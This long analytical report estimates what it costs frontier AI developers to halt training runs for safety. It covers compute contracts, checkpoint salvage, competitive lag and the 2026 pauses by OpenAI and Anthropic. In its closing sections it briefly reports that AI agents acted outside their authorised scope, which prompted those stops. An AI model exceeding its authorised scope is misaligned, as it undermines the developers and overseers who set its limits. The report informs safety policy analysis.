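The developer could raise more money, and OpenAI's plans already depend on doing so. According to the presentation Stan describes, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in from 2026 to 2030. Investors who would readily finance a two-week delay might hesitate to finance an indefinite one, especially if the reason for it made them doubt that the model would ever reach customers.

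Growth plans make a long hold even harder. OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. At a constant growth rate, revenue would increase by about 77% a year and reach $112 billion in 2028. Delaying the whole plan by two weeks would reduce the 2028 figure by about $2.4 billion, and delaying it by a year would reduce it by $49 billion. These are upper limits, since OpenAI would keep selling its existing models and one halted run wouldn't stop all its growth. The lost revenue counts as a delay cost, but the contracts limit how much spending the developer can cut when revenue falls short.

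The fees may also grow during a pause, because a developer that has ordered new clusters starts paying for each one when it arrives, whether or not training has resumed. Several clusters could arrive during a year-long pause, though few will in a pause of two weeks.

A company short of cash can also face a crisis before the money runs out if its loans have covenants, which are promises to the lender, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash. Lenders commonly check covenants every quarter, so a two-week pause might slightly affect one check, while a company on a year-long hold would have to pass about four. Little is public about the covenants on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own loans, but CoreWeave's three-month reserve gives some idea of what its lenders would tolerate. The subsidiary could cover the gap if a customer paid two weeks late, but not a year without that customer's fees.

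Renewals are different because the developer's commitment to pay ends with the contract. A two-week pause at a random time has less than a 1% chance of including the end date of a given six-year contract. For a year-long pause the chance is about one in six, so a developer with many contracts would probably see some of them expire. It would then have to sign for several more years without knowing when it could train again, or give up the chips and risk not getting them back.

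In 2026, whether a developer saved money by waiting to rent compute depended on the month. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times Australia. A developer that let a contract lapse in June and returned in October might have paid 37.5% more. A developer could have saved money by waiting for the price cut that SpaceX reportedly made in November.

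### Whether a safety halt counts as force majeure

A force majeure clause excuses a party from its obligations when an event beyond its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from performing. A developer that voluntarily halts a training run looks to have a weak claim under such a clause, because it chose to stop, even if it was following its own published policy. In addition, its main obligation is to pay, and a dangerous model does not prevent it from paying.

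A government order would strengthen the developer's case for not paying, because many force majeure clauses cover acts of government. But many also do not excuse payment, and an order to stop training one model would leave the developer free to use the chips for other work. If the government instead ordered the data centre to shut down, the cloud company could not deliver, and the developer would have a much better reason to withhold payment.

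In gas disputes in the 1980s, American courts generally refused to excuse pipeline companies from minimum payments because their own customers had bought less gas. But in *International Minerals & Chemical Corp. v. Llano* (1985), a federal appeals court excused a potash producer that had cut its gas use to comply with state air-pollution rules, because its contract reduced the minimum payment if the buyer was unable to take gas for reasons beyond its control. A developer with a similar clause could argue similarly if ordered to halt a training run, though the cloud company could reply that the chips were still usable.

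No public text appears to settle whether a developer that halts an AI training run still owes payment for its contracted compute. Until a contract or a court settles this, a developer planning for a halt should assume it will have to keep paying.

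## The half-trained model, its data and the engineering behind it

A developer that halts a run still pays for its chips but keeps nearly everything the run has produced. However, a reinforcement-learning run loses the model's unfinished attempts at tasks, even if the developer saves a checkpoint just before stopping. These attempts can amount to several hours of work if the tasks are long.

Keeping the checkpoint costs very little. It contains the model's weights (parameters) and, with the widely used training algorithm AdamW, two running averages for each weight. At about 14 bytes per weight, the checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes. Storing it would cost about $280 a month, assuming a monthly price of 2 cents per gigabyte.

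The dataset, code, reinforcement-learning environments and results of earlier experiments are separate from the checkpoint, and the next run can use them all. An estimate that counts the whole cost of developing the model as a loss should subtract their salvage value, because the developer still owns them. The $245 million in the earlier example covers only computing, so subtracting the dataset's value from it would understate the loss.

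The half-trained model is harder to value. If the run stopped during reinforcement learning, each checkpoint is already a working model. If it stopped during pretraining, the model's value depends largely on how the developer had planned the learning rate.

### How the learning-rate schedule affects salvage value

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate helps the model improve quickly at first, but the model settles into its best state only after the rate has fallen. For years most developers lowered it along a cosine curve, from a peak shortly after the start to about a tenth of the peak at the end:

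rate = peak rate × (0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(π × share of run completed)))

A developer using a cosine learning-rate schedule must decide the length of the run in advance. Halfway through, the learning rate is still 55% of its peak, whereas a run planned to end there would have lowered it to 10%. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared cosine schedules of different lengths on small language models. At each length, the best model came from the schedule that ended at that point, so a cosine run that stops early leaves a worse model than the same amount of computing could have produced.

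Lengthening a run that uses a cosine learning-rate schedule is awkward too. By the planned end, the learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again causes a jump in errors from which the model recovers slowly. A pause avoids both problems because the run resumes at the same point in the schedule.

The main alternative is a constant rate with a short final decay, or cooldown. Engineers also call it warmup-stable-decay. The developer raises the rate to its peak, holds it there for most of the run, and then lowers it steeply. The cooldown that worked best in the 2024 experiments was:

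rate = peak rate × (1 − √(share of cooldown completed))

No part of training before the cooldown depends on when the run will end, so the developer can start the cooldown at almost any point, or from a checkpoint saved weeks earlier.

In the same experiments, a cooldown over the last 20% of the run matched the cosine schedule almost perfectly on a 210-million-parameter model. On a billion-parameter model, the average benchmark scores were 46.23 with the cooldown and 46.26 with the cosine schedule. A cooldown of only 5% came close to matching the cosine schedule on a small model with an unusually long run. The largest test was a short run of an 8-billion-parameter model, so none of this is direct evidence about frontier models.

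*IMU-1* (2026), another small-model study, also found that a 20% cooldown matched the cosine schedule. Training error was 3.5% higher with a 10% cooldown, but only 2.0% higher with no cooldown. This is hard to explain except as noise, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) provides some theory behind the cooldown. It studies convex problems, which have no false low points where training can get stuck. For these, the upper limit on the error under a constant learning rate contains a logarithmic term, which a cooldown removes. The paper also calculates how to adjust the learning rate when extending a run to between 1.5 and 4 times its original length. Training a language model is not a convex problem, but the training curves of language models looked much like the predicted ones.

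Recent published models use this kind of schedule at large scale. Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion, both with a cooldown over the last 5 trillion. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that mainstream large projects have adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their schedules, so outsiders can't tell how much a stopped run at either company would be worth.

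### What it costs to finish early

Suppose the $490 million run in the earlier example used a constant rate and stopped halfway. The developer could turn the checkpoint into a finished, less capable model by running the cooldown immediately:

| Cooldown as a share of the shortened run | Extra training | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 days | $13 million |
| 20%, as in *Nemotron 3 Super* | 13 days | $61 million |
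| 25%, as in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 17 days | $82 million |

With a 20% cooldown, the developer gets roughly the model that a run planned to cost $306 million would have produced. The checkpoint's salvage value is that model's value minus the $61 million cost of the cooldown.

But a cooldown is more training, which a halting condition would normally forbid. The model also improves unusually fast during this stage. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model, calls the cooldown a period of rapid learning and says that much of the best data was saved for it. In the 2024 experiments, some benchmark scores jumped when the cooldown began. A model that has just crossed a danger threshold may therefore go well past it during a cooldown. For the same reason, tests on a checkpoint from the constant phase can understate the finished model's capabilities.

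A safer option is to go back to a checkpoint from before the developer found the dangerous capability and run the cooldown from there. Nvidia used checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which gives about 800 possible starting points over the whole run if the developer keeps them all. The developer would still have to test the resulting model, since the cooldown could bring the capability back.

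Engineers can also approximate a cooldown without further training by averaging the weights of several checkpoints. Nvidia did this throughout the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* run to estimate the model's quality after cooldown. In the 2024 experiments, averaging improved the model a lot but did not fully match a real cooldown. A halting condition that forbids only further training would still let a developer make a more capable model this way, so the condition should cover averaging too.

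### What ages during a long hold

If a model's training data ends in March, the model has no information about later events, and a six-month pause makes it six months more out of date when it reaches customers. A developer using a constant learning rate can partly fix this by adding new data after the run resumes. *IMU-1* gives this flexibility as its reason for choosing the schedule.

Time-limited data licences can expire during a pause. Reddit's 2024 IPO filing disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, so a one-year hold would use up between a third and half of the term. Whether a developer may keep training on data it copied before the licence expired depends on the contract, and most of these contracts are private.

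A checkpoint also fixes the model's architecture. *Nemotron 3 Super*, for example, divides parts of the model into 512 specialised sections, called experts, and uses 22 of them for each token. If researchers find a better arrangement while training is paused, they have to either convert the model with more training or keep a design that may cost more to run than a competitor's.

Reinforcement-learning tasks become less useful as models improve. Training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so a model learns little from a task if nearly every attempt succeeds. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of its scores is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time. By this measure, a task it almost always completes is about a twenty-fifth as useful as one it completes half the time. The tasks remain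 useful for the halted model because it hasn't improved during the hold. But they may train it only to a level that newer models have already passed, and the developer's next run will need harder ones.

Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year gives a rough idea of when to give up on a halted run. Finishing a half-complete run costs half the original price, whenever it resumes. The price of starting again falls by two thirds each year. The two are equal after:

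years = ln(1 ÷ share of run remaining) ÷ ln 3

| Share completed before the hold | Hold after which starting again is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 75% | 15 months |
| 90% | 25 months |

Pausing a run early can therefore make the checkpoint worthless within a few months, whereas a nearly finished model stays worth completing for much longer. The calculation assumes that the developer is allowed to resume and that the halted run gains nothing from the new algorithms. In practice, the run could use some of them, which would make the checkpoint worth keeping for longer.

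The ageing of a half-trained model is easy to count twice. If the run resumes, the developer loses money because the finished model is less competitive, and this loss is part of the delay cost. If the developer abandons the run, ageing lowers the model's salvage value. An estimate should include only one of these losses.

### Staff and data costs

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and was growing quickly, so it spent at least $1.2 million a year per person. Much of that was pay in shares, which came to $2.2 billion in the same six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

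At $1.2 million a year each, 200 people left idle for two weeks would cost about $9 million. The real loss is probably smaller, because researchers can move to other projects more easily than a cluster can. Still, Cottier and colleagues found that staff accounted for 19–33% of development costs for four older models, even excluding equity.

After a long hold, a developer may struggle to get back the engineers who worked on the run, even if none of them has left the company, because they may have joined other projects. They can be hard to replace. After months on a run, they know which data caused trouble, which warnings they can ignore and why they changed a setting in the third week, and some of this is never written down.

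Share awards give staff a reason to stay. Most of Anthropic's share awards vest over four years, so an employee who quits during a one-year hold gives up part of them. But about half of the $98 billion in stock options outstanding in June had already vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), so those options do less to keep employees.

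Less is public about the cost of data. Anthropic's largest publicly known data cost is a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) lists among the company's costs for 2025. Authors had sued Anthropic over books it downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement covered past copying, so halting a later run would not have reduced it.

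### Runs that developers drop for ordinary reasons

Developers also delay and abandon models because of disappointing performance. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, in April 2025 while it was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, the New York Times reported that training had finished and that Meta was discussing whether to drop the model.

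Behemoth still had some salvage value. Meta had already released Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model trained partly on Behemoth's outputs.

OpenAI had a similar setback in 2023. According to The Information, the company dropped Arrakis, a model meant to be cheaper to run, because it was less efficient than expected.

Final runs also take up less of the research budget than these cases might suggest. Denain and Wu arrived at their low shares by comparing what each company spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models. For each run, they used:

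cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and ran 50,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty. They matched each period of spending with models released about three months later, because companies finish training some time before release.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
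|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its research total leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns. All three figures measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because they use chips more efficiently than experiments do.

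Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. That would make the final run 25–83% of the total, a very different share from Denain and Wu's. Much of the gap arises because Cottier and colleagues counted only work towards one model, while Denain and Wu included basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu's company-wide share is more useful for judging whether a developer can afford to lose a run.

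### Whether a developer can write off a final run

On these figures, a large developer can afford to lose the computing. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the 100,000-chip run in the example would have occupied about 6% of them. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. A $245 million loss would have been less than 0.2% of that, and a sixth of the cost of its copyright settlement.

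Researchers expect many experiments to fail and learn something useful from the failures, but a large final run is meant to combine what they have learned into a model the company can sell. If that run takes 10% of research computing and the developer abandons it, much of the other 90% earns nothing until another run replaces it. The developer keeps what it learned but has to wait longer for the income, and that delay can cost far more than the abandoned run's computing.

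Ordinary cancellations are also a poor guide to what a developer would do after finding that a model was dangerous. Meta had little to gain from releasing a disappointing model. A model that crosses a danger threshold is likely to be among its developer's most capable, and customers might pay a great deal for it. The developer gives up much more by abandoning it, as OpenAI may have done when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in September 2026.

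A safety stop can also reduce the salvage value. Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for smaller models, but a developer may not want to do the same with a dangerous model, because the smaller model could pick up the same behaviour. If agents acted outside their authorised scope, the cause may be the training tasks or how the developer scored them. Engineers would then have to check the training environments before reusing them, and perhaps rebuild some. Restarting with the same data and methods would probably lead to the same finding.

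A developer avoids most of these losses if it stops before the run begins. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). It had no half-trained model to lose, though its data and environments could still become outdated during such a delay.

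## Time ceded to rivals

A developer that halts a run also releases its next model later. The cost of the delay is hard to estimate because it depends on what customers and rivals do in the meantime.

In the mildest case, the developer receives its revenue late. If customers wait and every later model is delayed by the same amount, the developer makes the same sales and loses only the interest on that revenue.

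Stopping a training run midway can delay a model's release, but the developer's other teams are often already working on its successor, which may still be released on schedule. The delayed model then has less time on sale before it is replaced, and the developer permanently loses the revenue from those weeks.

Some customers may also switch to a competitor and stay there. The developer then loses everything those customers would have spent, including on the older models they were already paying for.

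### A two-week delay in dollars

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, expects a new model to add 10%, or $5 billion, and delays that model by 14 days because of a pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI announced a reinforcement-learning pause of that length in August 2026. Two weeks of the extra revenue is about $190 million. The table also assumes that the model would have sold for a year and that the developer borrows at 10% a year.

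| What happens | Cost |
|---|---|
| Customers wait, and later models slip too | $19 million in interest |
| Customers wait, but the next model is on time | $190 million |
| Next model on time, 1% of spending leaves for three months | $315 million |
| Next model on time, 1% of spending leaves for three years | $1.7 billion |

Revenue from the same two weeks is either late or lost, so an estimate that includes both the $19 million and the $190 million counts it twice.

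Permanently losing 1% of customers' spending costs $500 million a year. Losing just 0.4% for one year costs as much as two weeks without the new model, so losing customers can easily cost more than the two-week delay.

Except for the interest, these figures are revenue, so an estimate of the developer's loss should subtract what serving those customers would have cost. If serving them takes 40 cents of each dollar, the $190 million falls to about $115 million, which is still more than the $84 million that the idle cluster cost in the earlier example.

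A faster-growing developer has more to lose from halting a run. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. At the tenfold rate, revenue rises by about 9% every two weeks, though halting one run would not stop all of that growth.

### Two weeks on the capability index

A delay can also be measured by how much the field progresses in the meantime. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It later estimated a rate of 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

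At either recent rate, the frontier rises 0.5 to 0.6 points in two weeks, far less than the index can reliably detect. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 161, with a 90% interval from about 159 to 164.

The top position changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. It treats any increase as a change, even one smaller than the measurement error. Many of these models also replaced one from the same company. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the leading company changed only nine times, which gives eight completed spells in the lead:

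| Company in the lead | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March to April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 180 |

The median spell in the lead lasted 11 weeks, and OpenAI led for 80% of the time. Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Fable 5, but the margin was so small that another edition of Epoch AI's scores still puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ahead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows OpenAI in the lead again by mid-September, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 164.

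The competitive harm from a two-week delay depends heavily on its timing. If Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 days later in spring 2025, it would have led for two days instead of 16. OpenAI could have released its next model two weeks late and still led for more than six months.

A developer that stops one run but keeps working on everything else falls behind by at most 0.5 to 0.6 points on average. Developers raise the index by improving their methods, data and training tasks as well as by completing large runs. Most of that work continues during the pause, and the developer can use some of it when the run resumes. It can also do some safety testing early, on the saved checkpoint, instead of after training. If the developer is the leader, the frontier may rise more slowly during the pause.

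This bound applies only to capability. New leaders have beaten the previous best score by a little over two points on average, so one rival release during a pause can still move a developer from first place to second.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer. Once such a model matches a paid one, the developer of the paid model has to compete with the price of renting chips. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore limits how long a developer can delay releasing a model before it loses much of its commercial value.

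Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to rise 8 points, rather than four. It was rising faster than that in early 2026, which explains part of the difference.

Newer results put the lag between four and seven months, depending on the task:

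| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, average to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capability for GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. These figures come from summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

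*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for, and argues that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If so, a general lag of four months would really be seven or eight.

When open-weight models are four months behind, a two-week pause uses up about a ninth of the developer's lead. A four-month pause uses up all of it if open-weight developers keep their pace, and the paused model may then have to compete with a free one from the day it is released.

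### Whether customers leave

Customers don't simply choose the lab that leads the index. Anthropic never led it between mid-September 2024 and early June 2026, yet by Todd's figures its revenue grew about three times as fast as OpenAI's.

One likely reason is that customers care about particular kinds of work. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. A developer that sells mostly to programmers could fall behind on mathematics for months and lose few customers, but it would be at greater risk from a rival's new coding model.

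Revenue growth is only indirect evidence of switching. A company may start paying Anthropic without leaving OpenAI, and many of Anthropic's customers may never have bought from a competitor. Market shares can shift quickly without any switching if new customers choose differently from existing ones.

If a stopped run delays its next model, a developer's customers have at least some substitutes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider the open-weight Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They also describe AI companies resetting customers' usage limits to win their business, which suggests the companies expect some customers to move.

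When switching is easy, customers leave sooner if a model is late, but they can also return as soon as it appears. In the example above, a 1% loss costs $125 million if it lasts three months and $1.5 billion if it lasts three years. A long-lasting loss requires something that keeps customers with the new supplier, such as a multi-year contract or software that their engineers have built around its model. The 1% is an assumption that cannot be checked against the revenue figures.

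### Whether lost time compounds

AI models now help build their successors, so a delay to one model could slow the next. If this effect is strong, a short pause might put a developer permanently behind.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to review internal data and interview researchers. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

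Anthropic's own estimates are similar but a little lower. It reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Some weeks earlier, it had reported at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

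The exact number is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on harder ones. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

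Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that they worked up to 12 times as fast as normal with the newest internal model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected to a staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

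Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that research goes 12 times faster, because AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If AI makes half the work go 12 times faster, the whole goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar point about code, that a large rise in the amount Anthropic's engineers write need not produce an equal rise in useful research. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

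OpenAI has mostly offered a target of developing an AI researcher by March 2028, towards which it reports "strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Epoch AI's data show that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is a clear increase in coding output, but it doesn't measure how fast OpenAI's models improve.

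If AI speeds up research equally for two developers on the same path, and a single pause puts one of them two weeks behind, the delay stays at two weeks but the gap in capability widens. The gap is 0.5 points when the field rises by 14 points a year and 1.1 points when it rises by 28.

The follower loses additional time only if the leader can use its position to widen the gap. The leader might earn more and buy more chips, as Todd suggests, or use a better model to do better research. The effect on research is small for a short pause. If a new model would make all research 10% faster and arrives 14 days late, the developer loses about a day and a half of research.

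Compounding may also have limits. Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers might not make progress in proportion to their number, because somebody has to divide the work among them and combine the results. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

### Stopping the internal use of a model

Researchers can keep using the developer's existing models if a halting condition covers only training, but nearly every project in the company slows down if the condition also covers internal use.

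By METR's central figures, Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If that is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Two weeks of research would then produce what normally takes about nine days, so the company would lose roughly five days of progress on everything, compared with the day and a half of research lost to the late model in the previous example.

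Five days is probably too high for a narrow halt. If only the newest model is off limits, researchers can return to the previous one and lose only the newer model's advantage over it. The calculation also relies on METR's 80% figure, which is little more than an informed guess.

A developer can use a model to speed up its own research before releasing it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and these were responsible for the productivity gains that METR described. Delaying a model's public release reduces revenue but doesn't slow research, provided that staff can still use the model. A developer that has to choose may therefore prefer delaying a release to stopping a training run.

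A safety rule can easily require the option that loses a developer more time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If crossing such a threshold required a developer to stop internal use, it would lose the models that were speeding up its research the most.

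### What a developer gains by starting later

A run that starts later can use better chips and better methods, which is why Epoch AI sets a limit on how long a run is worth continuing. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* derives that limit from a simple model. In its simplest form, for a fixed release date:

effective training = length of run × e^(−*g* × length of run)

Here *g* is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithms and hardware. A longer run does more computing but starts earlier, with worse algorithms and hardware. If algorithms improve threefold a year and, as Epoch AI estimates, the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, *g* is about 1.4. Effective training is greatest when the run lasts 1/*g* years, which gives the limit of 8.6 months.

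Under the formula, if safety work delays the start by 4.3 months and the release date stays the same, the run is half as long but still achieves 82% of the maximum effective training. If the run starts on time and then loses 4.3 months to a hold midway, it achieves only 50%, because it keeps the chips and methods it started with. This is another reason to stop before a run begins rather than midway.

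Frontier runs have been getting about 40% longer each year, and on that trend they would reach the limit in about May 2027.

Developers don't appear to plan their runs by this formula alone. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the theory against actual runs. According to a reply to the paper that still defends a limit of about a year, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

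Catching up can also take less computing than leading. Denain and Wu found that most research computing goes to experiments, and a developer that learns what works elsewhere can skip some of them. It might read a competitor's papers, study the competitor's model or train on that model's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. If followers save a lot of computing this way, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax did and Z.ai did not, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

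Anthropic evidently thinks copying is a real danger. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Cheap copying makes a lead less valuable, so a developer loses less by giving it up for a while. After a pause, the developer can also copy what its rivals have made public. But rivals can use the same public ideas and better methods, so starting later may give the developer a better model for its money without restoring its position relative to them.

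### The argument about China

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would help China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024), partly because a country that is well ahead has room to slow down when its models become dangerous. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), questioned the comparison with an arms race, since building advanced AI first may not count as winning if it could destroy the country that builds it.

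The size of the lead matters to both arguments. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score in March, about 19 weeks earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The gap between public models may understate the American lead because American developers have unreleased models, though Chinese developers may have them too.

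A pause by one American company has little effect on the national lead if the others continue. If OpenAI had kept GPT-6 Astra on hold in September, the best American model would have been Claude Fable 5.1, which scored two points lower. The United States would have lost about seven weeks of progress at first, and less once Anthropic or Google released a better model, so OpenAI's shareholders would have had far more reason to worry than the government.

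If all American developers paused for two weeks, they would use up about a tenth of a 19-week lead over Chinese developers, a modest loss if the lead exists partly to make such pauses possible. A pause of four or five months could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down as they caught up, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

The argument that stopping would help China is therefore weak against a short pause by one company and much stronger against a long halt across the whole American industry. Even against a long halt, the argument depends on the model strengthening the country that finishes it. A developer whose training run has just met a condition for halting has evidence that the model may also endanger the developer's own country.

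## What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026 after their AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) acted outside their authorised scope. Neither company appears to have given a dollar cost for any of these stops by early December. Their own accounts give most of the dates, and OpenAI has published some figures on how it allocated its chips.

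| Developer | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Probably late July to early August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | More than two weeks, at most 39 days |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Up to 11 days |
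| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Summer, most running again by the end of August | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Summer | Not published |
| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next frontier model | November to January | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's summer stop

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that lets models in training run code. It also stopped using its frontier models for research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, and engineers then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

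The two-week pause in reinforcement learning fell within this period. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company gave no exact dates, but Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* places the stop in July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training jobs, other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

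OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August once new security requirements were in place (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It's unclear whether the run had begun before the hold. OpenAI called it "planned" in August, but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run. If the run had not begun, OpenAI had no half-trained model losing value and could use the cluster for other work in the meantime.

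On 7 August OpenAI added a second restriction, requiring Astra, then unreleased, to run in more secure research environments. Early tests had suggested that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy, at which a model can attack well-protected systems without human guidance. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, so parts of its research may have waited six weeks.

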